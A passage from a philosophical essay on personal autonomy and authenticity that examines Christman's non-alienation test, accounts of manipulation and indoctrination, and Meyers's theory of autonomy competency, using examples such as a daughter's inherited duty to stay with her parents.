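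2. she has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
3. supposing that she engaged in sustained critical reflection on it, over a variety of conditions and in the light of an adequate description of the history that gave rise to it,
4. she would not be alienated from it, where alienation means "feeling and judging" that it has no lasting place in any life story she could accept, given her "diachronic practical identity"; and
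5. no factors that distort reflection would constrain the reflection we are imagining.

A diachronic practical identity is, roughly, the commitments and self-understanding that a person carries through time and acts from. Christman says that the five conditions together are generally sufficient for autonomy, though he calls his account of competence incomplete and concentrates on authenticity. The central question is now whether a person would repudiate the product of a process today, rather than whether she would have resisted the process in the past. This resolves the case of Alice, who rejects her craving today whatever she thought when she set out to acquire it. Christman also says that a person who is alienated from a trait and cannot get rid of it is not autonomous with respect to it, which is close to the condition Mele proposed.

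Christman replaced identification with non-alienation because he found identification ambiguous. It can mean acknowledging that a trait is part of oneself, which is too weak because an addict can acknowledge a craving he detests. It can also mean wholehearted endorsement, which is too strong because, Christman writes, everyone has some inner conflict and "ironic acceptance" of it may be healthy. A capacity for reflection is not enough either. Someone able to reflect may never do so, and may keep acting on motives that would appal her if she did. An unwilling addict may understand his life well and still be helpless against his addiction.

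For norms absorbed in childhood, it is sensible to require non-alienation rather than endorsement. Most people have never endorsed their table manners or their sense of what they owe a cousin, but they would not repudiate them either. Under Christman's test, they do not need to have done anything to make these norms their own.

### Feeling and judging

Summaries of the theory differ on what alienation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on feminist perspectives describes it as either a negative judgment about a desire or a negative emotional reaction to it. A review of Christman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it as a combination of judgment and emotional reaction. The review is closer to Christman's wording, which joins "feeling" to "judging" with "and". His earlier essay also supports the review's reading, since it describes an alienated person as having negative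 feelings about a trait and also needing to repudiate it.

If alienation requires both a feeling and a judgment, it is rarer, and more of what people have absorbed counts as their own. Suppose that Mina learns the truth about her aunt and concludes that her duty has no place in a life she could accept, but still feels as warmly about it as ever. The duty is no longer hers on the encyclopedia's version, but on Christman's it remains hers until her feelings change too, which sustained reflection might give them time to do.

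Neither version fits every case. Huck Finn condemns his loyalty to Jim but does not recoil from it. If a negative judgment is enough for alienation, his loyalty is alien to him, which few readers would accept, whereas Christman can say that it is his own. Friedman's unhappy housewife feels stifled by the principle that her place is at home but still judges it to be right. On Christman's wording, the principle is hers because she lacks the negative judgment, while the encyclopedia's version allows us to say that it is not. Christman could reply that her judgment would also change if she reflected long enough on where the principle came from, but this prediction might be wrong if her upbringing was thorough.

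### Quante's criticism

Quante argues that Christman has replaced one ambiguous notion with another. Christman sometimes writes that an autonomous person would not be alienated from her values, and sometimes only that she would not be deeply alienated from them. If any alienation prevents a value from being her own, Quante says, the test is as demanding as the wholeheartedness Christman rejects. If only deep alienation does, the test is too easy to pass, because Christman describes the person who fails it as unable to present even "a minimally settled sense of herself" to others.

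The charge that the test may be too demanding depends on Quante's definition of alienation, on which someone is alienated from a trait if she does not wholeheartedly affirm it. For Christman, she must actively deride the trait and want to reject and resist it. Many people are half-hearted about their duties without deriding them, so they are not alienated in Christman's sense.

The charge that the test may be too easy is harder to answer. Mina's cousin Teo despises the guilt that keeps him at home and wants to be rid of it. Suppose he also runs a shop, keeps his friends and can explain himself well to anyone who asks. If alienation must be severe enough to stop him from presenting a settled self, then by this test the norm behind his guilt is his own, which is surely the wrong answer. Christman would do better to drop the severity requirement and say that a firm wish to repudiate the norm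 is enough for alienation.

Quante instead thinks that a person's autonomy depends on her capacity to evaluate herself critically, whatever she concludes about a trait. She exercises this capacity as much in condemning a trait as in approving of it. He points out that between wholehearted endorsement and deep rejection, she may also endorse a trait with reservations, reject it and still function, find it unimportant, or leave the question open. In his view, deep alienation undermines autonomy only by damaging her ability to act, so Teo is autonomous. That may be true, but it does not settle whether the norm is his own. A person can condemn a norm autonomously, and his condemnation is a good reason to say that the norm is not his.

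Quante would give up the search for positive conditions. He proposes that we presume people are autonomous and examine a case only when someone has sufficient reason to challenge that presumption. Since we can never be certain that we have thought of every possible challenge, he concludes that the practice of treating one another as autonomous ultimately rests on trust.

Quante's proposal suits doctors and officials, who seldom know much about anyone's childhood, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere. But they still have to know what counts as a good challenge. Mina's brother might object that their parents lied about the aunt, and a neighbour might object that they took the children to church. The brother's challenge seems much more serious, and Christman can explain the difference if Mina would repudiate her duty on learning of the lie but not on being reminded of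 church. Quante's rule is a good one, but anyone applying it will need something like Christman's test.

### Who does the imagined reflecting?

Christman's test depends on what Mina would conclude in a situation she may never be in. Quante raises a problem about the standards she would use. If they are her own, they may come from her upbringing, and she may approve of what it taught her only for that reason. If they are ones that people in general find plausible, the answer no longer reflects Mina's own view.

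Weimer thinks the test will have trouble with psychological twins for a related reason, which is that a person's present psychology dictates how she would respond. Killmister describes Mele's pair. Ann is a philosopher who devotes herself to her work. Her colleague Beth prefers a more rounded life until their dean secretly has Beth's brain manipulated to give her Ann's values. But the twins would be reflecting on different histories, Ann on an ordinary career and Beth on what the dean did to her. If they share the usual feelings about tampering with people's brains, Beth will be appalled by her history and Ann will not. In the same way, Mina may repudiate her new sense of duty when she finds out about the hypnotist, and Christman, unlike Frankfurt, can then say that it was never hers.

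Weimer's worry is justified if the manipulator has also made his victim glad that he manipulated her. Christman then has to rely on his condition against distortion. In the essay he describes distorting factors as those that guarantee a particular result when a person appraises herself. If a hypnotist implanted gratitude for the hypnosis, that gratitude would guarantee Mina's approval, so her approval would not count.

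How informative the imagined reflection is depends on how much of a child's thinking the norm has shaped. Christman requires only piecemeal reflection, in which a person examines one part of her character at a time and relies on the rest. The Mina who endorses her duty can do this. She can compare it with her ideas about fairness between siblings and with what she would advise a friend to do, and there may be a definite fact about what she would conclude. For the deferential Mina, the answer may be just as definite but uninformative, because if she were asked to reflect on how she learned to obey her father, she would ask him what he thought.

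Reflection can also change what it examines. Christman gives the example of a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake her partner and the relationship. He notes that questioning a commitment can also weaken it within one person. If Mina's devotion would survive anything except a month of examining it, her alienation at the end of the month might result from the examination rather than be evidence that the devotion was never hers. Reflection can also mislead. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, as Christman reads it, Jude loves his cousin Sue, but when he reflects, his Christian upbringing leads him to mistake his love for platonic concern.

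Christman accepts that people systematically misunderstand themselves. Psychologists have found, for example, that people credit themselves with their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. He replies that his test does not require accurate self-knowledge. In his view, a citizen has the authority to speak for her values because others owe her that standing, not because she knows herself best.

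The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this hard to combine with a hypothetical test. If it is enough that Mina would not repudiate her values, other people can work out the answer without consulting her, and she could count as fully autonomous without ever asking what a good life is. The reviewer would require some actual reflection. That would restore the connection between autonomy and speaking for oneself, but people who have never reflected on their values would have less claim to protection from interference.

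Unpractised Mina is such a person, and it is doubtful whether the counterfactual has an answer in her case. Christman counts an education as distorting if it severely limits the opportunities to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. If her school was that bad, we have to imagine her reflecting without its influence, which means imagining a woman with a different education. One school might have made her a rebel, and another a thoughtful defender of her town's customs. Nothing about the actual Mina seems to determine which of these women we should consider. Her doctor could still follow Quante's presumption and treat the value as hers until someone has a good reason to think otherwise. Whether her schooling is itself such a reason depends on how it differed from the schooling most people get.

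## Ordinary upbringing and indoctrination

Most schools reward some recitation, and most parents tell small children what to do without explaining why. A historical theory therefore has to specify which ways of giving children values prevent those values from becoming theirs. Philosophers have usually answered this question for brainwashed adults and then applied the answer to children, but it fits children badly.

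### Influences that subvert reflection

Gerald Dworkin proposed one of the first historical conditions in the 1970s. Like Frankfurt, he held that a person makes a motive her own by identifying with it, but he added that she must do so with what he called procedural independence. She lacks it if she identifies with the motive only because other people manipulated her, deceived her or kept relevant information from her. Dworkin later wrote that defining procedural independence involves separating influences that subvert people's powers of reflection from those that improve them.

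On this view, unsuspecting Mina's approval of her duty does not count because her parents deceived her about the aunt, and we don't have to work out what she would think if she knew. The view also explains why a teacher who shows a pupil how to spot a bad argument does not threaten his autonomy, although she changes how he thinks.

But the condition is only as good as our account of what subverts reflection. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, similarly requires authentic values to have a causal history free of coercion and manipulation. Taken literally, that rules out most of what anyone learns at home, because parents carry screaming young children to bed, bribe them with stories, and keep a great deal of relevant information from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory that merely stipulates that some influences interfere with a person's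 reasoning does not explain why those influences threaten self-government and others do not.

### Bypassing a person's capacities

Ann and Beth are philosophers who have the same values because their dean had Beth's brain altered to match Ann's. Mele explains the difference between them by how they acquired those values. Ann could examine hers as she acquired them, and could have resisted. Beth had the same abilities, but the dean's brainwashers bypassed them. The abilities Mele has in mind can be fairly modest. They include assessing and revising one's values rationally, and identifying with a value after informed, critical reflection.

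According to Weimer, a person is compelled to have a value, in Mele's technical sense, if she got it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and this has left her practically unable to shed it. That is, nothing she could voluntarily do would put her in a position to drop the value, and nothing else will put her in that position. Mele makes two exceptions. Bypassing does not count if she arranged it herself, as Christman's novice does by entering the convent. She is also not compelled if she has, or once had, other attitudes that support the value, unless those are also unsheddable products of bypassing. If Beth had long envied Ann's discipline, her new devotion to work might not be compelled.

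Mele has good reason to require both that a value bypassed a person's judgment and that she cannot drop it before concluding that it is not her own. An advertising jingle can bypass someone's judgment and leave her with a liking for a brand that she drops as soon as she thinks about it. Many people also cannot drop values that are plainly theirs. Weimer borrows Frankfurt's example of Luther, who supposedly declared at the Diet of Worms that he could do no other. Luther's inability to abandon his convictions does not show that they weren't his own.

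### What makes teaching indoctrination?

Philosophers of education have proposed four criteria for indoctrination, based on the method of teaching, its content, the teacher's intention and the outcome for the pupil.

Under the method criterion, teachers indoctrinate when they use drill, repetition or emotional pressure in place of reasons. But children learn multiplication tables by drill, and nobody considers that indoctrination. A sect can also indoctrinate almost entirely by argument if it chooses which evidence to present.

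Antony Flew thought that content mattered, and that people indoctrinate when they implant doctrines, meaning beliefs that are false or that nobody knows to be true. But a biology teacher could make her pupils cling to the theory of evolution so stubbornly that no fossil would change their minds, while a father can tell his daughter that he believes in an afterlife and make clear that many sensible people don't. Flew's criterion is also hard to apply to values, because people disagree about whether anyone could know that the eldest child should stay.

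Ivan Snook argued that indoctrination depends on the teacher's intention. She indoctrinates if she intends her pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. This definition excludes a sincere teacher who grew up in a sect and thinks she is helping children see overwhelming evidence for its beliefs, even if they leave her class as closed-minded as she is. It also includes a cynical teacher who intends to close her pupils' minds but fails.

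Under the outcome criterion, a person is indoctrinated if their mind is closed to contrary evidence. A man can reach that state without a teacher, for instance by reading pamphlets alone after a bitter divorce, so the criterion must also require that teaching caused it. Some closed-mindedness also seems harmless. For example, few of us would give a fair hearing to the case for torturing cats.

These criteria are partly meant to determine when teachers deserve blame. Intention matters a lot for that, but much less for whether a value is the pupil's own. She comes away with the same attitudes and abilities whether her teacher was sincere or cynical, so the outcome seems more relevant to whether the value is hers.

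### Small children have little to bypass

At two, Mina had no capacity to assess or revise her values, so her parents could not have bypassed it when they taught her to share her toys. Read strictly, Mele's condition therefore does not rule out anything parents teach a child that young, whether they teach her to share with the neighbours or to hate them. If we instead count capacities the child will have later, parents bypass them every time they make her say thank you. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* argues that people have a right to form their attitudes in the light of reasons, and that even nudging can violate it. Such a right may be sensible for adults, but no parent could respect it in a toddler.

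The philosopher of education Richard Peters called a version of this problem the paradox of moral education. Parents and teachers want children to become people who act on reasons, but Peters accepted the finding of psychologists such as Piaget and Luria that giving young children reasons for rules has very little effect. Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, quotes his remark that children must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition".

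Peters thought children could come to hold values of their own through habit because some habits are intelligent. A girl may take her shoes off at the door automatically and still understand that the rule is meant to keep the floor clean. Unlike a girl who has only had the rule drilled into her, she can work out what to do when her socks are muddier than her shoes. Abdullayeva replies that this shows competence rather than authenticity. A woman from a religious home may question her faith, defend it and adapt it to new situations, even though her parents' wishes shaped the whole process by which she acquired it.

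Harvey Siegel suggests also giving children the habit of evaluating their other habits. Abdullayeva responds with the example of John Stuart Mill, whose father and Jeremy Bentham trained him in rational analysis from an early age. Mill came to feel that this habit was alien and fell into a depression. The example shows that parents can impose critical thinking like anything else. But Mill later recommitted himself to utilitarianism based on his own experience, and his training probably helped him see what was wrong and rebuild his values. A habit of evaluation differs from other implanted habits because a person can use it to evaluate the people who implanted it.

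### Nobody creates her own self

In 1980, Joel Feinberg sharpened the childhood problem into a paradox of self-determination. An adult needs a self to determine her own life, but she cannot have determined that self unless she already had an earlier one, and so on back to infancy. Feinberg answered that self-determination has no starting moment. In his view, even a very young child contributes a little to shaping herself through her temperament and reactions, and her share grows as each slightly more developed self helps to shape the next.

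Other philosophers conclude that autonomy cannot require self-creation. Susan Wolf calls literal self-creation "not just empirically, but logically, impossible" (quoted in Cushing, *Self made*, 2017). Robert Noggle's *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005) argues that the ab initio problem arises only if we assume that an authentic part of a self must come from another authentic part. The earliest part would then have to come from a self that created itself, which would have to exist already to do the creating and also not exist yet. Noggle rejects this requirement because nothing could meet it.

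Prasevic (2024), in *The Paradox of Moral Education*, traces the educators' paradox to a similar assumption, that people are free only if they are the original source of what they do. Denying determinism would not rescue this assumption, because a person has no more control over values she gets by chance than over values she gets from her parents. Prasevic recommends Frankfurt's theory because it does not need the assumption. But as we have seen, that theory also gives no grounds for objecting to the hypnotist's methods.

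Noggle's own account still gives a reason to object to the hypnotist. As Abdullayeva explains it, a child starts as a sort of psychological "soup", from which a stable set of core attitudes gradually emerges, along with the ability to reflect on them. Peripheral attitudes change easily, as when someone hears that a food is healthy and begins to prefer it. Core attitudes usually change only when a person needs to resolve a tension among them, as when the amount of suffering in the world leads her to give up her belief in God. Such changes preserve authenticity because the self is developing by its own logic, which is not the case when the changes come from brain surgery or a blow to the head.

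Noggle holds that the first self to emerge is authentic, however the parents produced it. He accepts this even for Edgar, whose crime-boss father encourages his violent impulses, and for Olivia, whose parents raise her to believe that women are naturally subservient and who wants above all to be a housewife. He says we can be outraged at what the parents did, but they did not suppress a better self. Like Copp, he treats the brainwashing of an adult differently, because an adult already has a self.

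Abdullayeva objects that Olivia cannot resist her desire to be submissive, so living by it is her only real option. This does not show that her values are not her own, since Luther had no other real option either, and his convictions were his own. Abdullayeva's alternative is more promising: a child's first attitudes are neither authentic nor inauthentic until the child is old enough to take a stance on them. That seems right about a four-year-old who insists on saying grace, since her insistence hardly expresses or violates who she is. But the proposal leaves open what stance she must later take for the attitude to be her own, and if approval is enough, Olivia's values are her own after all.

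### Judging early teaching by the adult it leads to

Perhaps early teaching should be judged by its effect on the child's future. Feinberg held that children have a right to an open future. *Foundation of Child's Right to Open Future* quotes his description of "rights-in-trust", which resemble an adult's rights of self-government except that others must save them for the child until he can use them. Parents can violate these rights before the child is able to use them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) repeats the example of someone who cuts off a small child's legs and so violates his right to walk in the future. Feinberg wanted courts to send children into adult life with as many opportunities as possible.

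"As many as possible" is hard to define. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day gains one possible future and loses several others. Parents who keep religion out of the home may make it as hard for a child to take up a faith as devout parents make it to leave one. Feinberg's suggestion that we look to the child's natural tendencies helps if she is restless or musical, but no child is born with a tendency towards a particular religious denomination. The right also concerns what parents owe their children, not whether a value is the child's own. Mina's parents may have wronged her by discouraging her from learning English, and she may still fully hold the duty to stay as her own value.

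Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers give a forward-looking account of authenticity. They argue that a toddler has no values of her own that teaching could respect or betray, so we should ask whether her early values are authentic relative to the responsible agent she will become. According to Abdullayeva, Cuypers holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows that it is right or wrong, controls what she does, and acts from values in her authentic outlook. Early teaching passes the test if neither the value nor the way parents instil it will stop the child from being responsible for what she later does. Parents fail this test if they terrify their daughter so much that she can never refuse them anything, and they may fail it if they never teach her that other people's pain matters. Praising her for sharing passes the test, even if they give her no reasons.

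This account improves on the bypassing account because it explains why some unreasoned teaching is harmless and some is even necessary. Abdullayeva objects that educating for moral responsibility offers children a moral life as the only option. That seems mistaken, since people can be morally responsible for what they do and still live very badly, as embezzlers do.

A better objection is that responsibility is too low a standard for authenticity. Olivia knows right from wrong in most things, controls her actions, and is to blame if she is cruel to her daughter. Her upbringing has left her responsible, so by this standard her belief in her own subservience may be authentic. Critics who doubt that the belief is her own already accept that she is responsible.

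*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) also looks to a person's future to explain how people can give themselves new values. If a new value follows from her old ones, she is only working out who she already was, and if it doesn't, the change seems not to be her doing. Callard answers that the earlier self can depend on the values the person is trying to acquire, rather than the other way round. This might fit a twelve-year-old who joins in her father's prayers because she hopes to see what he sees in them. A toddler has no such hope, so Callard's account cannot explain how anyone's first values become her own.

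### The tyrant's son

Wolf's best-known example, from 1987, is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator who adores him, gives him a special education and keeps him at his side. JoJo grows up to send people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes without hesitation. Wolf thinks he is nevertheless not responsible for what he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to recognise good reasons, in particular the reasons against cruelty.

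An inability to respond to reasons might also explain why a value is not a person's own. Some philosophers make responsiveness to reasons a condition of autonomy, and some apply a version of this condition to people who have absorbed oppressive norms. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling*, for example, cites Wolf for the requirement that an autonomous agent be at least moderately responsive to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests one argument for this requirement. If someone is committed to doing only what she has good reason to do, then in a sense she has not authorized a motive that leads her to do something else.

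The argument seems to prove too much. Anyone with mistaken values could say she meant to have correct ones, and then nobody's mistakes would ever be their own. Wolf's example doesn't support the argument either. JoJo troubles us because he passes Frankfurt's and Watson's tests of ownership, and we still hesitate to blame him. Even according to the encyclopedia, a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, so she may do wrong autonomously and not be to blame.

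We can test this by imagining that JoJo has a sister, whom the dictator raises to be generous, using the same methods just as thoroughly. She cannot see the appeal of cruelty, just as JoJo cannot see what is wrong with it. On Wolf's view she is responsible for her generosity, because she can recognise the reasons for it. But her father had just as much control over what she came to value. If JoJo's cruelty is not his own because his father instilled it, then her generosity is not her own either.

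Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, notes that JoJo's past matters only indirectly for Wolf, because his present incapacity is what excuses him. Someone born with the same incapacity would have the same excuse. Talbert also considers a harder case, another of Mele's examples, in which manipulators turn a woman, also called Beth, into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson. He argues that if she then injures someone out of malice, it is reasonable to blame her, because she acts from ill will whether or not she had any part in acquiring it. He expects his opponents to reply that the ill will is not really hers. But even if he is right about blame, we could still think that the manipulators had replaced her values with Manson's.

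JoJo's case therefore bears on responsibility more than ownership. An inability to see reasons does bear on ownership when those reasons matter by the person's own standards. Weimer imagines that, on the night before he appears at Worms, Luther sees reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages on which his views depend. If Luther could not take in the evidence, or could not adjust his convictions in response, we would start to doubt that he was governing himself. Weimer concludes that a person keeps a value autonomously only if she can rationally review it when unexpected evidence calls for that, and can act on what she concludes. We can apply this test to Olivia, Edgar and Mina without first deciding whether their values are good.

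### From bedtime manners to implanted values

Four hypothetical adults each hold a value sincerely. Ivo's parents withheld his bedtime story until he had said goodnight politely to everyone, and he now values courtesy. Ruth's parents took her to church before she could talk, but they answered her questions, let her read what she liked, and stayed close to her brother when he lost his faith. She is still devout. Silas is also devout, but he grew up in a closed sect with no outside friends or books, where his teachers told him that doubt was the devil's voice. Beth's dean chose her values and had them instilled in her.

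If we treat each criterion as a test of ownership, the results are roughly these.

| Criterion | Ivo: manners | Ruth: open religious home | Silas: closed sect | Beth: implanted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural independence | Own, unless bribes count as manipulation | Own | Not own | Not own |
| Bypassing, with inability to shed | Own | Own | Unclear for his earliest lessons | Not own |
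| Method | Not own, if drill counts | Mixed | Not own | Not own |
| Content | Own | Not own, if nobody knows her faith to be true | Not own, on the same condition | Depends on the value |
| Intention | Own | Own | Own, if his teachers were sincere | Not own |
| Closed mind as outcome | Own | Own | Not own | Own, if she can still reconsider |
| First self (Noggle) | Own | Own | Own | Not own |
| Later responsibility (Haji and Cuypers) | Own | Own | Depends on what he can still know and control | Not own |

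Most people would say that Ivo and Ruth have made their values their own, that Beth has not, and that Silas probably has not. Procedural independence gives this result only because we already know which influences we want to call subversive. The content criterion wrongly draws the line between Ivo and Ruth. Noggle draws it between Silas and Beth for a principled reason, but on his account nothing a sect does to its own small children can make their values less their own.

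Whether we can draw a principled line between Ivo and Beth depends on what bothers us about Beth. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes the two main explanations of why manipulated people seem unfree. Incompatibilists say they lack ultimate control over their actions. Many of their opponents say manipulation damages people's psychological capacities. If the incompatibilists are right, any line between Ivo and Beth is arbitrary, because Ivo had no ultimate control over his upbringing either. If the problem is damage, the difference between them is real, though it may be a matter of degree.

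Damage does not fully capture Beth's case, because her dean may have left her powers of reasoning intact. Weimer observes that a manipulator can make new values so central to someone's identity that she judges everything else by them and seldom questions them. Beth might still be able to review hers if she had cause to, and so pass Weimer's test. The problem in her case seems to be that the dean overwrote values she already had. Silas had no values to overwrite when his teachers began, and the problem seems to be that they left him unable to reconsider the ones they taught him. I doubt that any single criterion covers both cases, so a historical theory would do better to use two: whether someone overrode values the person already had, and whether the process left her able to revise the values she acquired.

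Neither condition has a sharp boundary. Nobody can name the exact age at which shaping a child becomes overriding her, and Silas may be able to question the sect's rules about food but not its account of hell. A line can be blurred without being arbitrary if there are good reasons to treat the clear cases on either side differently. Courts may need an exact age, and any age they choose will be partly arbitrary, but in a theory of ownership, a value can be more or less a person's own.

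When Mina's parents first taught her that the eldest child stays, they didn't override any view she already held. But she has had little practice questioning what she was taught, and it is unclear whether her school and home left her able to reconsider it. Even a full record of her childhood might not tell us. We would learn more by watching what she does when her brother offers to move in with their parents and asks her whether she still wants to stay.

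## Autonomy as a set of learned skills

If Mina's brother did offer to move in with their parents, she would have to work out what she wanted and then act on it. Some people are much better at this than others. The philosopher Diana Tietjens Meyers thinks that autonomy consists in being good at it, and that people learn it much as they learn to cook. On her account, a value is authentic when a person arrives at it by using skills in self-discovery (finding out what one is like and what one wants), self-definition (deciding what sort of person to be) and self-direction (living accordingly). She calls these skills together autonomy competency.

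*The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory* (Charles, 2006) traces Meyers's theory to a seminar on liberal feminism that left her with a dilemma. If women want certain things only because society has given them an inferior position, satisfying those wants seems to give in to injustice, but dismissing them disrespects the women. Meyers concluded that she needed to know why some desires deserve to be taken more seriously than others.

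### Seven skills and one norm

Meyers lists seven groups of skills in her chapter of *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), edited by Veltman and Piper. Suppose Mina applies all of them to the rule that the eldest child stays.

- Introspection: she notices that when she pictures herself leaving, she mostly dreads what her uncles will say, whereas what she feels in her mother's kitchen on Sundays is affection.
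- Communication: she asks a friend, who tells her that she only sounds excited when she talks about the job.
- Memory: she recalls a summer she spent working away from home, when she was homesick for a week and then wasn't.
- Imagination: she pictures herself at fifty in each life, and thinks of an arrangement nobody in her family has tried, such as going for two years.
- Reasoning: she asks why the duty should fall on the eldest rather than on whoever lives nearest, and whether her parents need anyone yet.
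- Self-nurturing: she can admit that she may have misjudged her own life for ten years without falling apart.
- Resolve, or what Meyers calls volitional skills: she does what she has decided to do, even when people press her not to.

Meyers describes resolve partly as the ability to resist pressure to give in to convention. Mina would need just as much resolve to follow convention if she decided to stay and her colleagues told her every week that she was wasting her talent. An earlier list, which Charles quotes, adds the interpersonal skills that people use to join forces and change customs that leave no room for their priorities. For example, the eldest daughters in Mina's town might campaign together for a day centre.

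Mina doesn't have to do any of this deliberately. Meyers thinks that children learn the skills from parents who model them and give them chances to practise, and that adults can use them without knowing how, just as they can walk around without knowing how they avoid bumping into things. Much of the time, people exercise the competency without thinking about it, by being sensitive to themselves and ready to deal with signs of conflict.

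### A self that emerges

Meyers denies that a real Mina exists beneath her upbringing, although Meyers once described autonomy as the difference between doing what one wants and doing what one "really" wants, which may suggest such a self. She gives two reasons. Nobody can strip away everything socialization has given them, so a search for an untouched core is bound to fail. And if a person merely found her authentic self, she could not change it, although being able to define oneself is a large part of what makes autonomy worth having.

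Meyers describes the authentic self as "the evolving collocation of attributes" that emerges as a person reflects, deliberates and acts (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Charles gives the example of a man who takes a job in a daycare centre. He will have to become more patient and more alert to children's feelings, or find other work, and either decision helps to shape who he is. In one of Meyers's examples, James takes on so many commitments that he becomes superficial. If he dislikes this trait, he needs to act to change it, perhaps by concentrating on a few projects.

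On this view, there is no fact about what Mina would have valued if nobody had brought her up, and autonomy doesn't depend on one. She also learned her skills from other people, but they are still her own, just as a woman's ability to cook is her own even if her grandmother taught her. This partly solves the ab initio problem, since autonomy can start from an ability that a child never endorsed. But Mina first had to use the skills on feelings and standards she had already absorbed, and these limited what she could arrive at, however skilled she was.

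Meyers also holds that people who use the skills well develop an integrated personality, in which their main traits and commitments do not contradict one another. They can still behave quite differently at work and at a funeral. Her later work tries to accommodate people whose gender, race and class place conflicting demands on them.

### One decision and a whole life

A person exercises episodic autonomy when she faces a particular situation, works out what she really wants to do about it, and does it. Programmatic autonomy concerns major life choices, such as whether to have children or what career to pursue. For Mina, whether to accept this job is an episodic question, and whether to be the one who looks after her parents is a programmatic one.

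Meyers argues that a series of good particular decisions is not enough for programmatic autonomy. Mina might decide thoughtfully to renew her lease, turn down one job, and spend the holidays at home, then see at forty-five that she has built a life she would never have chosen. Someone can also lack control of her life overall but be autonomous in parts of it. Meyers mentions an artist who is clinically insane and cannot manage most of his everyday affairs, but whose art expresses what he wants it to. If Mina's uncles had forced her to stay, she might still run the household entirely as she thinks best.

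Charles objects that Meyers's theory retains a masculine ideal of self-control because it makes programmatic autonomy necessary for full autonomy. Charles draws on Margaret Urban Walker's criticism of the "career self", a person who treats her whole life as a project to manage and account for. Walker associates this ideal with middle-class white men in industrial societies, and remarks that the idea of planning one's own life would have made little sense to most people a few centuries ago.

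Meyers's requirement is milder than this suggests. A life plan need only include one activity, value or emotional bond that the person consciously wants to pursue or sustain, so devotion to one's parents qualifies. Still, someone with casual work and no savings has little reason to survey her life as a whole, and Meyers has to count her as less autonomous. She does seem to have less control over her life. But it would be unfair to add that her loyalty to her sister is less her own than a lawyer's loyalty to his, and the distinction between episodic and programmatic autonomy doesn't require us to say so.

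### What girls and boys practise

In her 1989 book, Meyers claimed that gender socialization trains some autonomy skills and stunts others. Western girls learn to be receptive to feelings, which helps them with self-discovery, but they get less practice in self-definition and self-direction. For boys it tends to be the other way round. Mina's brother may have grown up expecting to choose his own career, but he may be unable to say whether he misses his parents.

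Meyers thought these losses were unequal. She argued that adults offer girls fewer kinds of life to choose from and fewer chances to practise choosing, and that girls learn to worry more about other people's opinions and to assert themselves less. She concluded that men were generally more autonomous than women, though she rejected Simone de Beauvoir's stronger view that a feminine upbringing eliminates autonomy.

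Her evidence came from social psychology of the time, including a finding that women were more likely than men to put off career decisions until they knew whom they would marry and what he would expect. This might show weak self-direction, but it might equally show good planning by women who knew that a husband's job would decide where they lived. The finding doesn't separate a lack of skill from a lack of options, and it describes people who grew up many decades ago. Charles adds that Meyers seems to assume a privileged home with a full-time mother. The claim that people stay bad at what they never get to practise is more plausible than the ranking of men above women.

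### Genital cutting

Meyers tested her approach on female genital cutting, the customary cutting or removal of parts of girls' and women's genitals. She asks about women who make a choice, such as a mother who agrees to have a midwife sew her closed again after giving birth. A girl whom adults hold down makes no choice to assess.

She does not conclude that every woman who complies lacks autonomy. Some women, she writes, decide that tradition, social cohesion, or marriage and children matter more to them than bodily integrity. People disagree too much about such values for anyone to infer that compliance is never autonomous. She also does not assume that women who refuse are more autonomous. A woman who refuses only because a visiting nurse told her to may be no more autonomous than a neighbour who complies because her aunt told her to.

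But Meyers also warns that even a "well-integrated and smoothly functioning self" may need rigorous scrutiny and a drastic overhaul. She therefore recommends education programmes that strengthen women's skills. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and take their own experience seriously. Another asked them to empathize with women who had become infected and the families of women and girls who had died. A third asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but came from different cultures, which could help a participant see that her faith and the custom are separable.

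These exercises build introspection, empathy and imagination without dictating a conclusion, but the choice of exercise can still favour one. A programme that asked women to empathize with a girl whom no family would accept as a bride would train the same skill and might push them towards keeping the custom. Meyers could reply that the women already hear about such girls from everyone in the village but may rarely hear about the deaths. This is a good reason to choose exercises about the deaths, provided that the teachers would accept either answer. If the aim is to increase autonomy, the programme has not failed when a participant thinks hard and still favours the custom for herself, though her autonomy would not entitle her to have her daughter cut.

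### Does the test hide a value?

Meyers describes her theory as value-neutral, but Paul Benson argues that it is weakly substantive because it says people need self-respect to exercise autonomy competency. If he is right, her test for autonomy requires a particular value, self-respect, even though it was supposed to allow any values.

In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Meyers answers that Benson conflates two questions: whether a theory prescribes what autonomous people choose, and which values it relies on to describe how they choose. Her own theory relies on many values, including rationality, creativity, resilience and self-esteem, but does not prescribe what people choose. She compares it to the experimental method, which depends on accurate data and replicable results but does not determine what scientists will discover. She doubts that any theory of autonomy could avoid relying on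 some values, since even rational choice theory requires consistency.

The distinction is sound, but it does not quite refute Benson, because a theory can be weakly substantive without ruling out any choices. They disagree partly about a label. A more important question is how much self-respect the skills require. Someone who is overwhelmed whenever she suspects she has made a mistake will be bad at revising her values, so she needs enough confidence to keep thinking despite her doubts. It is much less obvious that she must think her interests count as much as everyone else's. A humble monk may not think his do, yet may still know exactly what he wants.

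### Can a skilled person endorse a harmful norm?

Benson's college student could accurately introspect that she is ashamed of her body and reason efficiently about which treatments would reduce her shame. Critics conclude that the theory wrongly counts a norm as her own when the fashion industry has merely taught it to her well.

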